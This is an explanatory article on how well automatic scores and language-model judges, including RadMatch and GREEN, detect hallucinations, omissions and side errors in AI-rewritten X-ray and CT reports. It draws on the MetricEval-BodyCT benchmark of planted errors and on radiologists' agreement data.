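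With that cut-off, a hospital would review about 154 of the 513 X-ray reports and 122 of the 407 CT reports. Reviewers would read about 276 reports to catch 11, or about 25 for each one caught. Without the filter, they would have to read all 920, or about 84 for each one caught, so the filter would reduce the number of reports to read by 70%.

The software produced about 2.1 million structured X-ray and CT reports, so reviewers would still have to read the remaining 30%, or about 640,000 reports. At one minute each, this would take one person about 10,700 hours, or six years of full-time work.

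Eleven cases are also too few to show that the filter catches everything. A filter that missed 24% of such reports would still catch all 11 about one time in twenty. The true miss rate could be even higher, because the team chose the cut-off after seeing where the 11 reports fell.

The biggest problem is that the score measured the similarity between the model's output and the residents' corrected version, not between the output and the source report. Deleting an invented finding made the two versions less similar and so lowered the score. A hospital has no corrected version until someone has reviewed the output, so it would have to compare the output with the source. The team proposes this, but the study did not test it. The count of 276 is therefore probably optimistic.

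A low score is also a poor sign of hallucination in particular. A radiologist classified the main error in the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each type:

| Main error | X-ray | CT |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete transcription | 31 | 32 |
| Wrong or misplaced transcription | 16 | 13 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 3 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 2 |

Nearly two thirds of these reports had lost something. The team argues that omissions are easier to handle than inventions because they leave a visibly empty field. That would be good news for a hospital that cares about omissions, but it holds only if the whole field is empty. If the source lists three fractures and the field names two, the omission isn't visible. And if the model misses a finding and writes "not mentioned", the field contains a false statement about the source.

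The radiologist classified errors only in these 100 reports. If a report with a higher score gave the wrong side or severity, the filter would have missed the error and the table would not include it.

### Why rewording defeats the filter

Similarity scores can work for templates because a correct transfer keeps most of the radiologist's words. Suppose a ten-sentence report is scored by the average similarity of each sentence to its source. A perfect transfer scores 1.00. If one sentence puts a fracture on the wrong side and scores 0.90, the average falls to 0.99, a small drop that stands out if the other reports score 1.00.

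Suppose the software rewrites the same report for a patient. Every sentence is faithful, but each scores only 0.80 because the words have changed, so the average is 0.80. Any cut-off high enough to reject the template with the wrong side would also reject every plain-language version, good or bad.

Experiments with real reports show the same pattern. *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding model trained specifically to detect differences in side, size, severity and certainty. When short artificial descriptions differed in one such detail, the model ranked the closer match first 99.6% of the time. The team then planted one-sentence errors in whole reports and tested whether the model scored each faulty report lower than a harmless rewrite, which guessing would achieve half the time.

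When the harmless version only swapped a few synonyms, the model succeeded in 91% of comparisons on the Indiana chest reports. When a language model had paraphrased the whole report, the results on two other sets were close to guessing:

| Method | X-ray, all errors | CT, all errors | X-ray, wrong side | CT, wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-report similarity | 54% | 54% | 10% | 7% |
| Sentence-by-sentence similarity | 62% | 72% | 45% | 63% |
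| GREEN | 74% | 78% | 81% | 78% |

When the error was a wrong side, whole-report similarity did far worse than guessing, scoring the incorrect report above the faithful paraphrase more than nine times out of ten. The embedding represents the whole report as one list of numbers. Changing "left" to "right" alters one word and shifts those numbers very little, much less than a paraphrase that alters nearly every word.

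Comparing sentences separately helps because one wrong word then makes up a larger share of the text being compared. GREEN did better still, but it is slow. In the team's tests on one graphics processor, it took about 46 minutes per 1,000 pairs, while the embedding model took nine seconds. At those speeds, checking the 2.4 million structured reports in the Munich archive would take about 77 days with GREEN and six hours with the embedding model.

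Prabhu and colleagues suggest using embeddings for a first comparison that takes little compute and a judge such as GREEN for selected cases, but they have not yet tested this combination in practice. It might suit an archive of templates, where most correct outputs stay close to the source. With rewrites for patients, the first step would mainly select the texts whose wording had changed most, and a report that named the wrong side of the body could pass because the rest of it had hardly changed.

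## Planted errors in rewritten CT reports: the MetricEval-BodyCT benchmark

Most benchmarks for automatic checkers consist of chest X-ray reports, which are short. An abdominal CT report covers a dozen organs, so a checker has more to compare and more chances to make mistakes. When Charles Corbière and colleagues introduced a new scoring method in *RadMatch* in September 2026, they could test it only on chest X-rays, because no public set of CT reports came with radiologists' error counts. By November they had built such a set, MetricEval-BodyCT. A language model rewrote 100 CT reports three times each and planted errors in most of the versions, and radiologists marked the errors they found. Each version is an edited copy of its source report, as an AI rewrite is, whereas the candidate texts in ReXVal describe other patients.

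### Three versions of every report

The source reports come from several US centres and cover 100 patients, half with chest scans and half with scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The model rewrote the findings and impression of each report in one of about ten styles, such as terse, itemised or full of measurements. All three versions of a report share the same style and are similar in length, so only their content differs.

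The software planned the errors for each version in advance, all intended to be clinically significant. It used a false comparison only if the report mentioned an earlier scan, and in reports on normal scans it added findings instead of removing them. Of 1,075 planned errors, 1,072 appeared in the text. In a separate pass, a language model compared each version with its plan.

A model's check is weaker evidence than a human one. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), a radiologist and a trainee read 198 reports in which GPT-4 had been told to plant one specific error. GPT-4 swapped left and right as instructed in 95% of the reports meant to have that error, but planted a proper negation error in only 63% of those meant to have one. Most of the failures left something out of the impression instead of contradicting it. Some of the errors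 in MetricEval-BodyCT may also differ from the planned ones.

### What the radiologists logged

Two of four board-certified radiologists read each version, in shuffled order and without knowing what the software had planted. They logged each error they found, marked it significant or insignificant, and ranked the three versions of each report by fidelity. In 600 reads they logged 1,582 errors and marked 460 (29%) of them significant.

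| Planned errors | Versions | Errors logged per read | Hallucinations judged significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.1 | – |
| 1–2 | 84 | 1.3 | 17% |
| 3–4 | 100 | 2.7 | 26% |
| 5–7 | 100 | 4.2 | 35% |

In the control, shown in the first row, the radiologists read the 16 versions with no planned errors 32 times in total and logged three errors, none of them significant. So the model could change a report's style without doing much damage, which fits what Jeong and colleagues found with chest X-ray reports. But 16 versions is a small sample. Even if one in six such rewrites had a significant error, a sample of 16 would contain none about 5% of the time.

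The control also shows that radiologists rarely log errors in a sound text, so nearly all the errors they logged in the other rows are probably planted ones. Two radiologists read each of the 1,072 planted errors, which gave 2,144 chances to log one. Even if no entry in the other rows is a false alarm or a duplicate, the radiologists logged an error in only 74% of those cases.

*MetricEval-BodyCT*, the dataset's public page, also reports that 62 of the 600 reads recorded no error. At most 32 of these were reads of clean versions, so at least 30 times a radiologist found no error in a version that was supposed to contain a serious one.

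The next table sorts the logged errors by type. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the two radiologists' counts of that type.

| Type of error | Logged | Share | Agreement between radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 903 | 57% | 0.82 |
| Certainty | 229 | 14% | 0.59 |
| Omission | 135 | 9% | 0.66 |
| Severity or extent | 87 | 5% | 0.58 |
| Location or side | 57 | 4% | 0.66 |
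| Comparison with an earlier scan | 56 | 4% | 0.42 |
| Measurement or count | 52 | 3% | 0.82 |
| Description | 37 | 2% | 0.48 |
| Other | 26 | 2% | – |

The radiologists agreed most on invented findings and wrong numbers, which a reader can check against the source. Certainty and severity are more subjective. The figure for comparisons is uncertain because it is based on only eight of the 100 reports.

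### Planted as serious, read as minor

The errors the software planted were all supposed to be significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the errors they logged to be insignificant, and the same share of hallucinations. Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign. A false kidney cyst, for example, is an error, but few doctors would act on it.

This can't be the whole explanation. If 29% of the 903 hallucinations were significant, or about 262, then about 198 of the other 679 errors were significant, which is also 29%. The radiologists therefore judged omissions, wrong sizes and changes of certainty, taken together, not significant about as often as invented findings.

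The person planting an error also tries to make a single sentence dangerous, while the reader uses the whole report to judge whether the error would change this patient's care. A false nodule may change nothing for a patient with cancer throughout both lungs, but in a healthy smoker it would lead to another scan.

Seeing the planner's label may narrow this gap, because it is easier to accept a label than to arrive at the same one independently. The clinician who checked the labelled pairs from Lu and colleagues objected to only 7%. Some of those pairs were meant to be harmless, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The MedVAL physicians, who saw no such labels, also graded more texts harmless than planned.

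A judge trained on planted errors and the planner's labels learns the planner's standard for which errors are dangerous, so it may flag many rewrites that a radiologist would release.

The share of hallucinations that radiologists judged significant doubled from the lightly altered versions to the heavily altered ones. The model may have made up more serious findings when it had to insert more errors, or radiologists may judge an error more harshly after finding several others in the same report. The radiologists marked 35% of the errors in chest reports as significant, compared with 24% of those in abdominal reports.

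### Counting errors is easier than weighing them

The two radiologists agreed more closely on the total number of errors (tau = 0.69) than on the number of significant errors (tau = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.49). The number of errors the software had planted predicted a radiologist's total as well as the other radiologist's count did (tau = 0.70), but there is no comparable reference for which errors are significant.

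The drop is partly due to the radiologists marking an average of only 0.77 significant errors per read. Many versions therefore tie at zero or one, and a single disputed error can reverse the order of two versions. According to the dataset's page, two radiologists agree 90% of the time on which of two versions of a report has more errors, and 76% of the time on which has more significant errors. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

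Other recent studies of AI-written chest reports found similar disagreement about risk. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists used the same risk definitions and gave the same grade to 55% of the reports. The weighted kappa, which penalizes small differences in grade less than large ones, was 0.446. When the radiologists rated the safety of the abnormal findings alone, they gave identical labels in every case.

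Radiologists can disagree even on whether a sentence needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed reports, and only 74 of the 369 corrections to AI-written reports (20%) came from more than one reviewer. The share was 15% for reports written by human radiologists. None of these reports had planted errors. Planted errors give reviewers definite faults to find, so the 0.69 in MetricEval-BodyCT is probably higher than it would be for ordinary rewrites.

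### From a report to a list of findings

RadMatch, the scoring method, compares two reports finding by finding. A language model reads the reports, and much of the counting follows fixed rules. In the main experiments, the model is Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google that runs on two consumer graphics cards.

The model first splits each report into findings, with one observation per finding. "Liver and spleen normal" becomes two findings, and a fact repeated in the report's findings and impression sections is listed once. For each finding, the model records whether it is normal or abnormal, which side of the body it is on, any change since an earlier scan, and any measurements. It keeps hedges such as "possibly" word for word.

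At this stage the model also assigns each finding to one of four tiers:

- **Critical:** life-threatening, so someone must tell the treating doctor within minutes
- **Urgent:** needs attention within hours or days
- **Notable:** needs follow-up, further tests or treatment, or belongs in the patient's record
- **Routine:** a standard normal statement, or a finding that needs no action

The model then pairs findings that concern the same thing, even if they contradict each other. For example, if the source reports a collapsed lung on the left and the rewrite puts it on the right, the two findings form a pair. Otherwise, the same mistake would count twice, as an omission and as a hallucination. One broad statement can also match several findings, so "lungs clear" contradicts every lung nodule in the source.

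The software then grades each pair on ten attributes: normal or abnormal status, side, location, extent, grade (such as mild or severe), appearance, diagnosis, certainty, change since an earlier scan, and measurement. It rates each difference as nil, minor or major. Fixed rules grade status and side, and the language model grades attributes that depend on wording. A change of one step in severity, such as from mild to moderate, is minor, and a change of two steps is major. Certainty is graded in much the same way, so changing "possible rib fracture" to "rib fracture" is major, while "probable" and "consistent with" are one step apart.

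The rules for size errors are based on thresholds at which doctors change what they do. If a rewrite changes a lung nodule's reported size from 5 mm to 7 mm, the error is major, because doctors start to consider follow-up scans at 6 mm.

In the last step, RadMatch counts significant errors, which are important findings that were missed or contradicted, plus findings that were unsupported or seriously misstated. This count excludes routine findings and minor differences, but RadMatch also keeps a broader count of all errors. The software stores each step, so a radiologist who disputes a score can look up the pair of sentences behind it.

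### Why a missing "no pulmonary embolism" is critical

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and it can kill within hours. Suppose a doctor orders a CT scan to look for one in a patient who is short of breath. The sentences below are invented, but the verdicts follow Corbière and colleagues' published rules.

| Source report | Rewrite | Tier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
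| "No pulmonary embolism." | (nothing) | Critical | Significant error |
| "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe." | "8 mm nodule in the right lower lobe." | Notable | Significant error |
| "Small left pleural effusion." | "Moderate left pleural effusion." | Notable | Minor error |
| "Degenerative changes in the spine." | (nothing) | Routine | Not significant |
| (nothing) | "Calcified granuloma in the left lung." | Routine | Not significant |

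The rewrite has two significant errors. It leaves out a sentence, a less obvious error because the sentence reports nothing abnormal. It also puts a nodule in the wrong lobe, which matters because a doctor has to find the same nodule again on the next scan.

RadMatch treats the omitted finding as critical because it answers the question the doctor asked. Under its rules, a finding that addresses the reason for the scan takes the tier of the suspected disease, whether the radiologist found the disease or ruled it out. A doctor who has only the rewrite can't tell whether the radiologist ruled out a clot or forgot to mention it, and may start blood thinners or order another scan. CRIMSON, which ignores normal findings, would not penalise the omission.

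The verdict depends on the reason for the scan. If the scan was part of a routine check-up, or if the software isn't given the reason, "no pulmonary embolism" counts as a routine statement and omitting it carries no penalty. A hospital that used RadMatch would therefore have to supply the doctor's request with each report.

Changing the sentence to "No definite pulmonary embolism" would be a minor error in certainty, while changing it to "Pulmonary embolism" would be a major error because it reverses the finding.

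The same rules are one way to decide which omissions are minor in the colorectal cancer rewrites by Garg and colleagues. Leaving out a simple kidney cyst would not count as a significant error. A lung nodule under 6 mm is normally routine too, but not when the scan is done to follow a cancer, so some of the lung lesions in the 39 reports with "minor" omissions could count as significant.

### RadMatch beside the other scores

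The table shows the strength of correlation with radiologists' counts, measured by Kendall's tau. The first column is for ReXVal and the other two are for the CT benchmark. "One question" means the team gave Gemma both reports and asked only for the number of clinically significant errors.

| Score | ReXVal: all errors | CT: all errors | CT: significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
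| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| One question | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Number of words in the text | 0.59 | 0.02 | – |

The last row shows that the word count of a candidate report predicts the radiologists' error counts in ReXVal better than BERTScore or RadGraph F1 does. Longer candidates contain more findings that don't belong, so a score can do well on ReXVal partly by reacting to length. In MetricEval-BodyCT, versions with many errors are no longer than versions with few, and the older scores barely predict the number of errors. Their results on rewrites for patients would probably be closer to those in the CT columns.

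RadMatch agrees with each radiologist on significant errors slightly better than the radiologists agree with each other (0.45 against 0.40), but this doesn't mean it is better than a radiologist. The confidence intervals overlap, and both radiologists' counts are noisy. A consistent score can agree with each radiologist more than they agree with each other, because only the radiologist's counts add noise to that comparison. By a rough estimate, a perfect score would agree with each radiologist at about 0.6.

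Asking Gemma a single question takes a fraction of RadMatch's computing time. Its answers correlate better than RadMatch's with the radiologists' total error counts, and about equally well with their counts of significant errors. But Gemma overcounted significant errors. It reported an average of 2.40 per version, about three times the radiologists' 0.77 and close to the 2.64 errors of all kinds that they logged. RadMatch averaged 1.15, about 50% more than the radiologists. RadMatch's tiers are therefore useful for a hospital that wants to send only dangerous rewrites to a radiologist, even though they don't raise the correlation by much.

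The error counts depend on which language model reads the reports. On the CT reports, strong models counted an average of between 2.2 and 2.9 errors per version, while the small MedGemma 1.5 4B counted an average of 11. Even with the same model and settings, four runs gave identical counts for only 76% of the CT pairs. A hospital that changed models couldn't compare its error rates from before and after the change.

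### Radiologists review the decisions

Three radiologists also reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, 48 of them CT, with one radiologist per study. They confirmed 98.5% of its matching decisions and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors of some kind.

The radiologists agreed less with RadMatch's judgments of significance. Of the 100 errors it had labelled significant, they kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and rejected four altogether. They also raised ten errors from insignificant to significant and added three significant errors that RadMatch had missed. This made 88 significant errors, of which RadMatch had labelled 75 (85%) correctly.

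The radiologists confirmed 99.7% of RadMatch's grades for individual attributes, but most of those grades were "no difference", which is easy to confirm. When RadMatch graded a difference as minor or major, the radiologists agreed in only 73% of cases overall and 47% in abdominal CT reports.

The reviewers saw each decision before they judged it, so these rates measure how often they accepted a decision, not how often a radiologist working alone would have reached it. They still overruled a quarter of the "significant" decisions.

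### One team, one benchmark

Corbière and colleagues built both RadMatch and the benchmark on which it comes first, so their idea of what counts as a finding, an error and a significant error could have shaped both, even unintentionally. The dataset's page lists the fidelity ranking as its primary target, whereas the November paper uses significant errors. This choice matters because RadMatch leads the other published scores on both but reaches the radiologists' level only on significant errors. On the fidelity ranking, its tau is 0.51, compared with 0.65 between two radiologists.

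RadMatch's results on other teams' data are somewhat reassuring. It led the published scores on ReXVal. On RadEval's expert-marked chest reports, its tau with significant errors was 0.52, compared with 0.23 for CRIMSON. Much of that lead reflects differences between patients in how many errors their reports contain. When the team compared only candidate reports about the same patient, the lead shrank from 0.27 to 0.10. RadMatch and CRIMSON had the same tau on a set of paired reports from CRIMSON's makers, scored by the makers' method.

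### Planted errors and natural ones

Which errors a benchmark plants affects its results. *ReXErr* (2024) was developed with radiologists to imitate common human and AI mistakes. *CorBenchX* (2025) objects that ReXErr put exactly three errors into every report, a pattern real reports don't have, and left out confusion between left and right. MetricEval-BodyCT varies the number of errors and includes left-right errors. But its versions average 3.6 planned errors and only 5% have none, whereas most of the AI rewrites that clinicians have checked were acceptable.

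Because the altered CT reports start as copies of the source, they resemble rewrites in how much of its content they keep. By RadMatch's measure, they keep 90% of the critical and urgent findings, while the AI-generated chest reports in RadEval's set have only 20% of those in their references.

The mix of errors is less realistic. More than half of the errors the radiologists logged were hallucinations, and 9% were omissions. In the Munich cancer trial and in GPT-5's shoulder reports, omitted findings were more common than invented ones.

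This affects how far RadMatch's results apply to rewriting. Its overall error count has a tau of 0.63 with the number of hallucinations radiologists logged, but only 0.08 with the number of omissions. The low tau for omissions doesn't prove that RadMatch overlooks dropped findings, because it compares a count of all errors with one uncommon type, and the number of omissions differed between versions in only 33 of the 100 reports. A better test would use rewrites from a model that wasn't told to make mistakes. The 100 rewrites from the Munich trial would be a good start, since radiologists have already graded the errors in them.
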